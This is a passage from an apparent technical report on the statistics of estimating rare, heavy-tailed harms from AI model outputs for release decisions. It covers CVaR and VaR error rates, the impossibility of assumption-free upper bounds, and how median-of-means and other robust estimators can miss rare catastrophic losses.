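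The corresponding result for CVaR requires a finite variance in the tail. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove that the error of the plug-in estimate is then approximately normal in large samples, with standard error

$$\frac{1}{(1-q)\sqrt{n}}\;\text{SD}\big[(X-\text{VaR}_q)^+\big].$$

At $a$ = 3, this is 21% of CVaR, twice the relative error of VaR. At $a$ = 1.5 and $a$ = 1.1 it is infinite.

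Testers can even compute a confidence interval for VaR without assuming anything about the tail, using a method Shevchenko describes. The number of outputs above the true VaR follows a binomial distribution, whatever the distribution of severities. With 1,000 outputs and $q$ = 0.99, that number is between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, and whenever it is, the true VaR lies between the 17th largest and the 4th largest severity in the test. At $a$ = 1.5, those severities would typically be about 15 and 40. No similar interval exists for CVaR, for a reason that Bahadur and Savage's theorem makes precise below.

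VaR is sometimes harder to estimate than CVaR. Zwingmann and Holzmann show that when few severities lie near VaR, the error in its estimate can shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the plug-in CVaR estimate keeps its usual rate. Gaps in the severity scale can also make the CVaR estimate less accurate. Suppose exactly 1% of outputs have severity 100 and the rest have severity 0, so that CVaR at level 0.99 is 100. A test of 1,000 outputs has a 46% chance of including fewer than ten harmful ones, which makes the estimate too low, and the estimate can never be too high. Bartl and Eckstein prove that, even for bounded severities, the typical error includes an extra term of order $L/n$, where $L$ measures how steeply VaR rises near the chosen level. VaR can easily jump there if the judge uses only five grades.

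### How much data it takes to halve the error

When the variance is finite, the typical error of a plug-in mean or CVaR shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times the data. When $a$ is between 1 and 2, the largest observation dominates the error. That observation grows like $n^{1/a}$, and averaging divides it by $n$, so the error shrinks like $n^{-(1-1/a)}$ and halving it takes $2^{a/(a-1)}$ times the data.

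| Tail exponent $a$ | Typical error shrinks like | Extra data to halve the error | Outputs needed before severities rarer than 1 in $n$ make up only 10% of CVaR at level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | 3,200 |
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times | 100,000 |
| 1.1 | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times | 10 trillion |

Collecting 10 trillion outputs at a billion queries a day would take 27 years. Plain sampling is therefore impractical when exponents are near 1, even under the table's assumption of a judge who scores every output correctly.

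These rates describe typical errors. A regulator may care more about the failure probability $\delta$, on which the plug-in estimate does worse. For a Pareto distribution with $a$ above 2, Bartl and Eckstein show that the chance of an error larger than a fixed size can fall no faster than $n^{-(a-1)}$, whereas under the normal approximation it would fall exponentially. If testers know only that the variance is finite, the best error bound for the plug-in CVaR grows like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$ as $\delta$ shrinks. Cutting $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% therefore makes the bound ten times wider, compared with 1.4 times under the normal approximation. Median-of-means and modified CVaR estimators can fix much of this weakness.

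### Why no upper bound is possible without assumptions

A cautious regulator might ask for an upper confidence bound instead of an estimate. This is a number calculated from the test that is at least as large as the true mean 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of severity. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful bound of this kind exists. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) give a short proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by adding a tiny chance of a huge loss to the distribution.

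The Pareto distribution with $a$ = 1.5 has a mean of 3. If we change it so that one output in ten million has a severity of ten billion, the mean rises to about 1,003, but a test of 1,000 outputs misses the new case 99.99% of the time. A valid 95% upper bound on the mean must be at least 1,003 in 95% of tests on the changed distribution. Since only 0.01% of those tests include the new case, the bound must also be at least 1,003 in 94.99% of tests on the original distribution, where the mean is only 3. The added severity can be as large and as rare as we like, so the same argument works with a million or a trillion in place of 1,003. A valid upper bound must therefore be infinite in at least 95% of tests on the original distribution.

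CVaR is never smaller than the mean, so an upper bound on CVaR would also be an upper bound on the mean. Since the theorem rules out an upper bound on the mean, it also rules out one on CVaR.

The added loss is less contrived here than it would seem in many other applications. A model might nearly always refuse dangerous requests but, once in ten million tries, give working help with a weapon that could kill thousands. A release threshold for catastrophic harm exists largely because of such cases.

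Testers need a known upper limit on the variance, say $\sigma^2$. Assuming only that the variance is finite does not help, because the added loss is finite and so leaves the variance finite. A case with probability $\epsilon$ and a very large severity $y$ adds about $\epsilon y^2$ to the variance, so $\epsilon y$, the amount it adds to the mean, is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A test of $n$ outputs will probably reveal any case much more common than $1/n$, so a case that stays hidden can add about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ to the mean. A limit on a lower moment, such as the average of $X^{1.2}$, works in the same way but allows a larger hidden contribution. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that any confidence interval based on such a limit must become unboundedly wide as the permitted $\sigma$ grows.

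The test cannot supply $\sigma$. A variance is an average of squares, so missing a rare loss can distort an estimate of the variance just as it distorts an estimate of the mean. Continuing to test until the results settle down does not help either. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the original theorem allows testers to decide after each observation whether to continue.

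### Lower bounds remain possible

When losses cannot be negative, a tiny change in probability can raise the mean without limit but cannot lower it far below what ordinary outputs contribute, so lower confidence bounds are possible. Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* describes a general method, which takes the smallest value of the quantity of interest among all distributions close enough to the sample to be plausible.

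Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that a convenient test is valid for any non-negative severities, with no condition on the tail. To test whether the mean could be as low as $m$, calculate

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-t+t\,\frac{x_i}{m}\right).$$

The product resembles a gambler's total money. The gambler starts with one unit, stakes a fraction $t$ of the current total on each output in turn, and gets back the stake multiplied by $x_i/m$. If the true mean is at most $m$, these bets do not make money on average, so a total of 20 or more is evidence, at the 5% level, that the mean is above $m$. Zhu and Duchi prove that the test stays valid even if we choose the best $t$ after seeing the data.

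The twenty severities in the first worked example had a mean of 5 and a largest value of 50. Under this test, the 95% lower bound on the true mean is about 1.6. Changing the largest value to 500 raises the plug-in mean to 27.5 but the lower bound only to about 2.6, because one extreme output is weak evidence about how often such outputs occur.

Without assumptions about the tail, a test can show that a model's mean harm is above a release threshold, but not that it is below it. A regulator can therefore block a release based on the data alone, but approving one based on an estimated mean or CVaR also requires an assumption about outputs nobody has seen.

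### Every distribution has a near-twin

Bahadur and Savage's argument uses absurdly large losses, which might suggest that reasonable tails are safe. Dang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, prove a stronger result. Take any distribution $p$ with a finite mean, a sample size $n$ and a small failure probability $\delta$. There is another distribution $q$ with three properties:

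- No test based on $n$ observations can tell $p$ from $q$ with an error rate of $\delta$ or less.
- The means of $p$ and $q$ differ by at least $\frac{1}{32}\epsilon_{n,\delta}(p)$, where $\epsilon_{n,\delta}(p)$ is the error defined below.
- No range of severities is more than twice as likely under $q$ as under $p$. If $p$ has a finite variance, the variance of $q$ is at most twice as large.

To define the error, Dang and colleagues trim from $p$ the small share $0.45\log(1/\delta)/n$ of its probability that lies farthest from the mean. Let $\mu_p$ be the original mean, and let $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ be the mean and standard deviation after trimming. Then

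$$\epsilon_{n,\delta}(p) = |\mu_p-\mu^*| + \sigma^*\sqrt{\frac{4.5\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the part of the mean that lies in the trimmed tail, and the second is ordinary sampling error in what remains.

When the first term is larger, $q$ is a mixture of three parts $p$ and one part trimmed distribution. For the Pareto distribution with $a$ = 1.1, $n$ = 1,000 and $\delta$ = 1%, trimming removes severities above about 275, which make up 0.2% of outputs. The twin, $q$, has three-quarters of the original probability above 275, with the rest spread over lower severities. Its tail has the same exponent, but its mean is 9.4 instead of 11. A test of 1,000 outputs would contain on average 2.1 severities above 275 from the original and 1.6 from the twin, a difference too small to detect reliably. Whatever method testers use, its estimate must be off by at least 0.78 more than 1% of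 the time for one of the two distributions.

That error is modest, but it comes from a twin that Dang and colleagues designed to keep a comparable tail. A cruder twin with no severities above 275 has a mean of only 4.7. In 13% of tests on the original distribution, no severity above 275 would appear, so the test could not rule out the cruder twin.

The theorem matters most for how fast errors shrink. With a Pareto tail and $a$ between 1 and 2, both terms of $\epsilon_{n,\delta}(p)$ shrink like $n^{-(1-1/a)}$. The factors of 8 and 2,048 in the table above therefore limit every estimator that must also work on the near-twins, including median-of-means, which Dang and colleagues show is optimal in this sense up to a constant factor. Better estimators can make very large errors rarer, but they cannot achieve the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. The same limit applies to CVaR. Even if the testers knew the exact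 VaR, they would still have to estimate the mean of a Pareto tail, and from about ten observations instead of 1,000.

Dang and colleagues present the result as a reason to look for extra structure that would rule out the near-twins. Their example is symmetry, which allows much better estimates when a distribution is known to be symmetric about its mean. Harm is not symmetric, because most outputs cause none and a few may cause a great deal. For severity, the obvious candidates are an assumed formula for the whole tail and a maximum possible loss.

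### What a cap on harm buys

A known maximum $B$ defeats Bahadur and Savage's argument, because the added loss can no longer grow without limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to give an interval that is valid for any severities between 0 and $B$:

$$\text{sample mean} \pm B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the interval misses the true mean. With 1,000 outputs and $\alpha$ = 5%, the margin is 4.3% of $B$. For a judge's score between 0 and 1, that is 0.043, which is often good enough. For deaths, with the world's population of about 8 billion as the physical maximum, it is 340 million deaths per output.

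*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that Hoeffding's interval is often wider than necessary. Empirical Bernstein intervals use the sample variance to narrow it, with a correction because the sample variance may underestimate the true variance. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that Gaffke's method is as precise as possible in large samples.

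When harm is rare, any valid upper bound on the mean loss depends on the cap, the largest possible loss. Suppose the cap is \$1 billion and all 1,000 tested outputs are harmless. If 0.299% of outputs caused the maximum loss and the rest caused none, a test of this size would still find no harm 5% of the time. A valid 95% upper bound on the mean must allow for this, so it can't be lower than about \$3 million per output. For CVaR at level 0.99, the bound can't be lower than about \$300 million. In general, with a cap of $B$, showing at 95% confidence that the mean is below a limit $\tau$ takes at least $3B/\tau$ harmless outputs in a row, which is three million for a \$1 billion cap and a limit of \$1,000 per output.

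The cap also changes the true CVaR, by an amount that depends on the tail. The following values are for the CVaR of Pareto severities at level 0.99, with every severity above the cap reduced to the cap. The exponent 0.7 is Maillart and Sornette's estimate for data breaches.

| Tail exponent $a$ | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
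| 1.1 | 326 | 473 | 598 | 724 |
| 0.7 | 3,600 | 19,400 | 165,000 | infinite |

At $a$ = 1.5, the choice of cap barely affects CVaR, and testers need a cap only to obtain a valid bound. At $a$ = 0.7, the cap largely determines CVaR. Raising it from a million to a billion multiplies CVaR by more than eight, yet 94% of tests of 1,000 outputs would contain no severity above a million and would therefore look the same under either cap.

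A lower cap that engineers can enforce gives a much tighter bound than a physical maximum. If an AI agent can spend at most \$10,000 per task, and spending is the only harm at issue, 1,000 harmless tasks can support an upper bound on average harm as low as \$30 per task instead of \$3 million. This improvement disappears if the agent can also cause losses that the spending limit does not cover, such as by leaking a customer database.

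## What does median-of-means guarantee?

If testers draw outputs independently and severity has a finite variance, median-of-means gives an estimate of mean harm whose error exceeds a stated bound with probability at most δ. For very small δ, that bound is much tighter than the sample mean's. But the bound is proportional to the standard deviation σ. When rare cases account for most of the harm, σ can be so large that even an estimate of zero satisfies the guarantee.

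The method has four steps:

1. Choose δ and set the number of blocks to $k = \lceil 8\log(1/\delta)\rceil$, where the logarithm is natural and the brackets mean rounding up. For δ = 5%, $k$ is 24.
2. Split the $n$ severities into $k$ blocks of $m = n/k$ each, without looking at their values.
3. Average each block.
4. Take the median of the $k$ averages.

Several groups invented median-of-means independently in the 1980s and 1990s. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) traces it to work on optimisation by Nemirovsky and Yudin, on sampling from large discrete structures by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, and on algorithms that summarise data streams by Alon, Matias and Szegedy.

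Suppose a random split puts the twenty severities from the first worked example into five blocks:

| Block | Severities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 50, 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 3, 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 20, 0, 1 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0, 4, 0, 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5, 0, 1, 3 | 2.25 |

The median of the five averages is 3, and the sample mean is 5. If the largest severity rises from 50 to 500, the sample mean jumps to 27.5 but the median stays at 3.

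The estimate also depends on $k$. A single block gives the sample mean, 5, and twenty blocks of one observation give the ordinary median, 1. A release rule would therefore have to fix $k$ in advance, so that a developer can't choose the value that gives the lowest estimate.

### The theorem and its proof

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give the standard theorem. For independent observations with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the median-of-means estimate $\hat\mu$ satisfies

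$$P\left(|\hat\mu-\mu| > \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}\right) \le e^{-k/8}.$$

With $k = \lceil 8\log(1/\delta)\rceil$, the error is therefore at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof first bounds the error of a single block's average, which has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt m$. By Chebyshev's inequality, this average differs from $\mu$ by more than $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ with probability at most 1/4. A block is bad if its average is off by more than that amount.

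The median can miss $\mu$ by more than $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ only if at least half the blocks are bad. Each of the $k$ blocks is bad with probability at most $1/4$, so the expected number of bad blocks is at most $k/4$. Because the blocks are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability that at least $k/2$ are bad is at most $e^{-k/8}$. This step fails if the blocks are not independent, as in an adaptive campaign.

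The theorem is somewhat cautious. For 24 blocks, $e^{-k/8}$ is 5.0%, but the exact chance of 12 or more heads is 0.7%.

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the sample mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$. Lugosi and Mendelson note that this is essentially the best possible bound if we know only that the variance is finite. The next table gives both bounds as multiples of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, the standard error of the sample mean.

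| Failure probability δ | Blocks | Bound for the sample mean | Bound for median-of-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 37 | 10 | 12.1 |
| 0.01% | 74 | 100 | 17.2 |
| 0.0001% | 111 | 1,000 | 21.0 |

Median-of-means has a tighter bound than the sample mean only when δ is below about 0.6%. At the usual 5%, the sample mean's bound is less than half that of median-of-means. The advantage at small δ matters most to someone who runs very many tests and needs all the estimates to be close at once.

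Since $k$ depends on δ, regulators who want 95% and 99.99% confidence will generally get different estimates from the same data. Devroye and colleagues prove that no single estimator achieves bounds of this form over a wide range of δ for every distribution with a finite variance, although some do if the variance is known to within a constant factor.

### When the variance is infinite

Median-of-means still works if the variance is infinite, as long as a moment of order $p$ between 1 and 2 is finite. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) contains a short proof with explicit constants. Let $m_p$ be an upper limit on the average of $|X-\mu|^p$. With probability at least $1-e^{-k/8}$,

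$$|\hat\mu-\mu| \le (8m_p)^{1/p}\,m^{-(p-1)/p}.$$

The argument has the same two steps, but uses a bound on the $p$-th moment of a block average instead of its variance. The testers can calculate the estimate without knowing $p$ or $m_p$, but they need both to calculate the error bound.

For a fixed number of blocks, the bound shrinks like $n^{-(p-1)/p}$. Devroye and colleagues prove that no estimator can achieve a faster rate for all distributions with the same $p$-th moment. The Pareto distribution with $a$ = 1.5 has a mean of 3 and finite moments only for $p$ below 1.5. With 10,000 outputs and 24 blocks, the bound is smallest when $p$ is about 1.36. Even if testers knew $m_p$ exactly, they could then guarantee with 95% confidence only that the error is at most about 4.8, which is larger than the mean they are estimating.

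### A rare catastrophe

Suppose one output in 10,000 causes a loss of 1,000,000 and all others cause none. The mean loss is 100 per output, and σ is just under 10,000. Testers sample 10,000 outputs, choose δ = 5% and split them into 24 blocks of about 417 outputs each.

Each block has about a 4% chance of containing a loss. The median is above zero only if at least 12 of the 24 blocks contain one, and the chance of that is below one in 20 billion. The estimate is therefore practically always zero, even when the testers saw a loss of 1,000,000.

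The theorem still holds because its error bound is about 980, and an estimate of zero is only 100 below the true mean. In the proof, a block with no losses averages 0 and counts as good, while a block with one loss averages 2,400, which is 2,300 too high, and counts as bad. So the good blocks are exactly the ones that contain no losses, and taking the median discards the evidence of harm in the others.

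Repeating the test would not reveal the problem. Ten independent teams would all get zero, and the model would pass a release threshold of 50 every time, although its true mean is twice that limit. With the sample mean, the model would pass only when the test contained no losses, which happens 37% of the time. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) has separate results for how far median-of-means is from its own average and how far it is from the true mean. In this example, the first distance is almost always zero and the second is 100.

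More data helps only once losses appear in most blocks. A block is more likely than not to contain a loss when it has more than about 6,900 outputs, or about 166,000 outputs in total across 24 blocks. The estimate is usually zero below that total and usually jumps to about 144 just above it, because a block of 6,931 outputs with one loss has a mean of about 144.

### Errors on the low side

Median-of-means estimates the median of a block average rather than its mean. Minsker (2023), in *Efficient median of means estimator*, identifies the gap between the two as the main source of the method's bias. When losses are skewed to the right, with many small values and a few huge ones, the median of a block average is usually below its mean, so the method tends to underestimate the mean loss. The rare catastrophe is an extreme case of this tendency.

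For a Pareto distribution with $a$ between 1 and 2, the average of a large block falls below the true mean with probability close to $1/a$, which agrees with the 80% Taleb found by simulation for $a$ = 1.25. At $a$ = 1.5, about two-thirds of block averages are too low, so the median of 24 of them is too low in more than 90% of tests. The following values are for tests of 10,000 outputs. Half of all tests give an estimate below the "typical" one, and half give one above it. For the rare loss, almost all median-of-means estimates are the same.

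| Severity | True mean | Typical sample mean | Typical median-of-means, 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, $a$ = 1.5 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Pareto, $a$ = 1.1 | 11 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| One loss of 1,000,000 in 10,000 outputs | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At $a$ = 1.5 the shortfall is small and may not matter in practice, but at $a$ = 1.1 the typical estimate is about half the true mean. Median-of-means also removes the occasional very high values that keep the sample mean correct on average.

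Smaller blocks make the bias worse. Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, simulated a power-law distribution with $a$ = 4, a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.19. The error of median-of-means stayed roughly flat until the number of blocks reached about $\sqrt n$, then grew as bias became the main source of error. They also prove that the bias stays small with up to about $\sqrt n$ blocks if the third moment is finite.

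That is a strong condition to place on harm. A Pareto distribution has a finite third moment only if $a$ is above 3, and most of the exponents fitted to cyber losses and epidemics are below 1. The rare catastrophe does have a finite third moment, because its loss can't exceed 1,000,000. But its distribution is so skewed that the version of the theorem in Lugosi and Mendelson applies only to blocks of at least 40,000 outputs, and a block of 40,000 contains four losses on average.

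### The case for median-of-means

The main argument for median-of-means is that no other method could do much better under the same assumptions. For small δ, the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee for every distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$. The bound for median-of-means is four times as large, so its dependence on σ, $n$ and δ is the best possible.

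Both bounds describe the worst distribution with a given variance. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) mentions this limitation, along with the large constants. Dang and colleagues avoid the limitation with an error measure that adapts to the distribution. In the rare-catastrophe example, their measure trims the rarest 0.0135% of cases. The loss has a probability of only 0.01%, so the trimming removes it completely and the measure equals the true mean, 100. Median-of-means is optimal by this standard up to a constant factor, so with 10,000 outputs an estimator can't be expected to do much better than miss the entire loss.

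Robust estimators can also be more accurate in ordinary use. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) compared the mean squared error of several methods on simulated Pareto data. The sample mean did well at $a$ = 4. At $a$ = 2.5, the sample mean did worse than a variant of median-of-means that weights the observations at random, because the sample mean gives extreme values so much weight. Standard median-of-means was slightly less accurate than the variant. Mean squared error suits someone who wants to be close to the truth on average, but it treats underestimating by 100 as no worse than overestimating by 100.

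A more careful developer could report the estimate plus the error bound. In the rare-catastrophe example this gives 0 + 980 = 980, which is a valid 95% upper bound on the mean loss. But the developer would have to know from some other source that σ is at most 10,000.

Reducing the margin in this upper bound to 100, the size of the mean itself, would take about 960,000 outputs. Knowing the largest possible loss can be more useful than knowing σ. If the developer knew that no loss could exceed 1,000,000, a test of 10,000 outputs, all harmless, could support an upper bound as low as 300.

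### Do newer estimators avoid the problem?

Since 2012, statisticians have developed estimators with better constants. These estimators differ in how they treat extreme observations, so the rare-catastrophe example is a useful test of them.

The trimmed mean that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse uses half the data to set lower and upper limits, then averages the other half after replacing any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. For δ = 5% and 10,000 outputs, the upper limit is roughly the 27th largest of 5,000 values. Those 5,000 values contain only about 0.5 losses on average, so the upper limit is practically always zero, and so is the estimate.

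Minsker takes the median over many overlapping blocks instead of a few separate ones. If slightly more than two moments are finite, this reduces the constant in the error bound from $\sqrt\pi$ to $\sqrt2$ in large samples. The $\sqrt\pi$ comes from a large-sample analysis of standard median-of-means that is sharper than the theorem above. With blocks of the same size as before, a single loss still appears in only about 4% of them. The median stays at zero until the test contains about 17 losses, but only one is expected.

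*Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in $\mathbb{R}$* (Lee and Valiant, 2020) gives an estimator that achieves the constant $\sqrt2$ for every distribution with a finite variance, without knowing the variance, as $n$ grows and δ shrinks. It starts from a median-of-means estimate $\kappa$ and discards a fraction $\min(\alpha(x_i-\kappa)^2, 1)$ of each observation's distance from $\kappa$, so the most extreme observations lose the most. The parameter $\alpha$ is set so that the fractions add up to $\frac13\log(1/\delta)$. For δ = 5% this sum is almost exactly 1, so the total amount discarded is equivalent to about one observation. If the test contains a single loss, the estimator removes 99.9% of it and the estimate is 0.14.

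Lee and Valiant explain their choice of this amount using rare events like the one here. The number of rare events in a test has a skewed distribution, so a count far above the mean is more likely than one equally far below it. Subtracting $\frac13\log(1/\delta)$ from the count balances the risks of overestimating and underestimating. For a release decision, however, underestimating is worse because it can let a dangerous model through.

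Olivier Catoni's 2012 estimator requires a known upper limit on σ. The sample mean is the value $y$ at which the differences $X_i - y$ add up to zero. Catoni's estimate is the value at which they add up to zero after each is passed through a function that grows only logarithmically. This function reduces the effect of extreme observations without eliminating it. If σ is known to be 10,000, a test with one loss gives an estimate of about 76.

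The estimates depend on how many losses the 10,000 outputs contain:

| Number of losses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 37% | 37% | 18% | 6% |
| Sample mean | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Median-of-means | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping blocks (Minsker) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial discarding (Lee and Valiant) | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 200 |
| Catoni's estimator, σ known | 0 | 76 | 152 | 228 |

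None of these methods can detect a loss that is missing from the data. Catoni's comes closest to a solution because it keeps most of a loss that the testers do see and has a much smaller error margin. Its 95% upper bound would be the estimate plus about 245, compared with 980 for median-of-means, and a margin of 100 would take about 60,000 outputs instead of 960,000. But someone must supply σ. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, describe this as a trade-off between methods that adapt to an unknown distribution, such as median-of-means and trimmed means, and the sharpest estimators, which are tailored to a known limit on a moment.

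Another approach guards against only one kind of error. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart (2026) point out that the usual standards of optimality treat overestimates and underestimates as equally undesirable, although a decision-maker worries mainly about being too optimistic. Their estimator rarely overestimates the mean of a non-negative reward and is otherwise as close to it as possible, with no assumption about how heavy the tail is. For harm, the optimistic error is to underestimate a non-negative loss. Guarding against that error requires an upper bound on the mean, which Bahadur and Savage proved impossible without an assumption about the tail.

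## How is CVaR estimated when losses are heavy-tailed?

Statisticians have adapted robust mean estimators to CVaR by discarding or capping very large observations, taking a median over blocks, and using separate samples for VaR and the tail average. These methods produce huge errors less often than the plug-in estimate does. But at level 0.99 their guarantees require either tens of thousands of outputs or numbers that testers rarely know, and the methods can miss most of the harm from a rare, large loss.

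One example shows the differences. Suppose one output in 500 causes a loss $L$ and the rest cause none. At $q$ = 0.99, losses make up a fifth of the worst 1% of cases, so the true CVaR is 0.2$L$. In a test of 3,000 outputs, the plug-in estimate is the average of the 30 largest severities, and about six of those are losses. The estimate is right on average and falls between 0.07$L$ and 0.37$L$ in 96% of tests. (Some of the theorems assume that severities vary continuously. Tiny differences among the harmless outputs would satisfy this condition without noticeably changing the numbers.)

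### Discarding or capping the largest severities

Prashanth and colleagues discard severities that look too large for the amount of data collected so far:

1. Choose δ, a power $p$ above 1 and at most 2, and a number $M$ known to exceed the average of $|X|^p$.
2. Estimate VaR by $\hat v$, the severity ranked $n(1-q)$ from the top.
3. Give the $i$-th output a cut-off of $B_i = \left(\frac{M\,i}{\log(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/p}$.
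4. Add up the severities that lie between $\hat v$ and their own cut-offs, and divide by $n(1-q)$.

The cut-off rises during the test, so a large loss counts only if it comes late enough. Holland and Haress (2020) trace this rule to online learning, where data arrive one at a time, and call it unintuitive in other settings (*Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*).

In the example, the average squared loss is 0.002$L^2$. If testers know this, and choose $p$ = 2 and δ = 5%, the cut-off reaches $L$ only at output 1,498. The estimator therefore throws away about half of the losses and gives 0.1$L$ on average, half the true CVaR. The same outputs in a different order could give a different estimate. A larger $M$ would keep more of the losses but widen the error bound, which is proportional to

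$$\frac{M^{1/p}}{1-q}\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1-1/p}.$$

The published theorem mistakenly refers to the plug-in estimate, but its proof is about a truncated one. The theorem would be false for the plug-in estimate, because it implies that the chance of a large error falls exponentially as $n$ grows. *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2020) proves that, for every Pareto tail with a finite mean, this chance can fall no faster than the power law given earlier. The published theorem's proof also starts from a formula that counts a discarded tail severity as $\hat v$, while the estimator as defined counts it as zero. This smaller mismatch matters little in large samples, because the cut-offs discard at most about $\log(1/\delta)\log n$ observations on average.

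Kagrecha and colleagues propose capping instead. Their clipped estimator lowers every severity above a fixed cap $b$ to $b$ and then calculates the plug-in CVaR, so a huge loss still counts, but only as $b$. Their theorem on the estimator's error holds only if $b$ exceeds a minimum that depends on $q$, on an upper bound on a moment of the severity, and on the error that testers will accept. For an error of at most 0.1$L$ in the example, $b$ must exceed 4$L$. A cap that high changes no severities here, and the theorem then requires about 135 million outputs for 95% confidence. If testers knew that no loss could exceed $L$, an older bound for losses with a known maximum would require about 530,000. The plug-in estimate is within 0.1$L$ of the true CVaR in 85% of tests of 3,000 outputs, so both bounds are very loose.

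Small errors in the moment limits can also badly distort the estimate. In simulations by Kagrecha and colleagues, an algorithm had to find which of ten options had the lowest CVaR at level 0.95. Five options had heavy tails, and the other five, including the best, had light tails. With correct inputs, the formula set the cap at about 13, and the algorithm did well. With slightly wrong inputs, such as $p$ = 2 instead of 1.9, the cap dropped to about 6.7, and the algorithm did very badly because a cap that is too low makes heavy-tailed options look safer than they are. Adding to the cap a term that grows slowly with the number of observations nearly restored the original performance.

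### Taking the median of block CVaRs

Kagrecha and colleagues also adapt median-of-means to CVaR. They split the observations into $k$ blocks, calculate the plug-in CVaR of each block, and take the median. Their theorem and its proof both concern this estimator. They show that if each block is long enough, the estimate misses the true CVaR by more than a chosen amount with probability at most $e^{-k/8}$.

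Testers need no moment limits to calculate the estimate, but they do need them to know whether their blocks are long enough. Whatever the distribution, the theorem requires blocks of at least

$$\frac{8\log 24}{1-q}$$

outputs. That is 2,543 at $q$ = 0.99 and about 25,400 at $q$ = 0.999. For δ = 5%, which takes 24 blocks, the minimum at $q$ = 0.99 is about 61,000 outputs in total.

Suppose testers ignore this condition and split the 3,000 outputs of the example into 15 blocks of 200. The CVaR of each block is the average of its two largest severities. About 67% of blocks contain no loss and have a CVaR of zero. A block with one loss has a CVaR of 0.5$L$. The estimate, which is the median of the block CVaRs, is above zero only if at least eight of the 15 blocks contain a loss, so it is zero in 92% of tests. In nearly all the others it is 0.5$L$, two and a half times the true value of 0.2$L$.

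With 15 blocks, $e^{-k/8}$ is 15%, but the theorem does not apply to blocks this short. It rules out an estimate of zero in this example only if each block has at least 14,000 outputs, which is more than 200,000 in total. This requirement is conservative, since the median is usually above zero once blocks are longer than about 350 outputs. But 15 blocks of that length still require more than 5,000 outputs.

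The result depends on how many blocks contain a loss, as it does with median-of-means, even though this method uses each block's CVaR instead of its mean.

### Separating VaR from the tail average

Holland and Haress use one half of the data to find the tail and the other half to measure it:

1. Calculate $\hat v$, the plug-in VaR, from one half.
2. In the other half, replace every severity below $\hat v$ with zero.
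3. Estimate the mean of the resulting values with a robust method, such as median-of-means or Catoni's estimator.
4. Divide by $1-q$.

Because the halves are independent, testers can treat $\hat v$ as a fixed number in the third step, and the existing theorems about robust means apply. If $n$ is the number of outputs in each half, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-q}\left(c\,\sigma_q+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt2\,\gamma}\,\text{VaR}_{(1+q)/2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

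with probability at least $1-5\delta$. Here $c$ depends on the robust method and $\sigma_q$ measures the spread of severities in the tail. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are lower and upper limits on how steeply the distribution function rises near VaR.

The proof covers the theorem's estimator but requires up to twice the theorem's minimum sample size. That minimum is large for any distribution. The lower limit $\gamma$ must hold over a range of one unit above VaR, where the distribution function can rise by at most $1-q$, so $\gamma$ is at most $1-q$. The proof requires $n \ge \log(1/\delta)/(2\gamma^2)$. At $q$ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, which takes δ = 1%, each half must contain at least 23,000 outputs.

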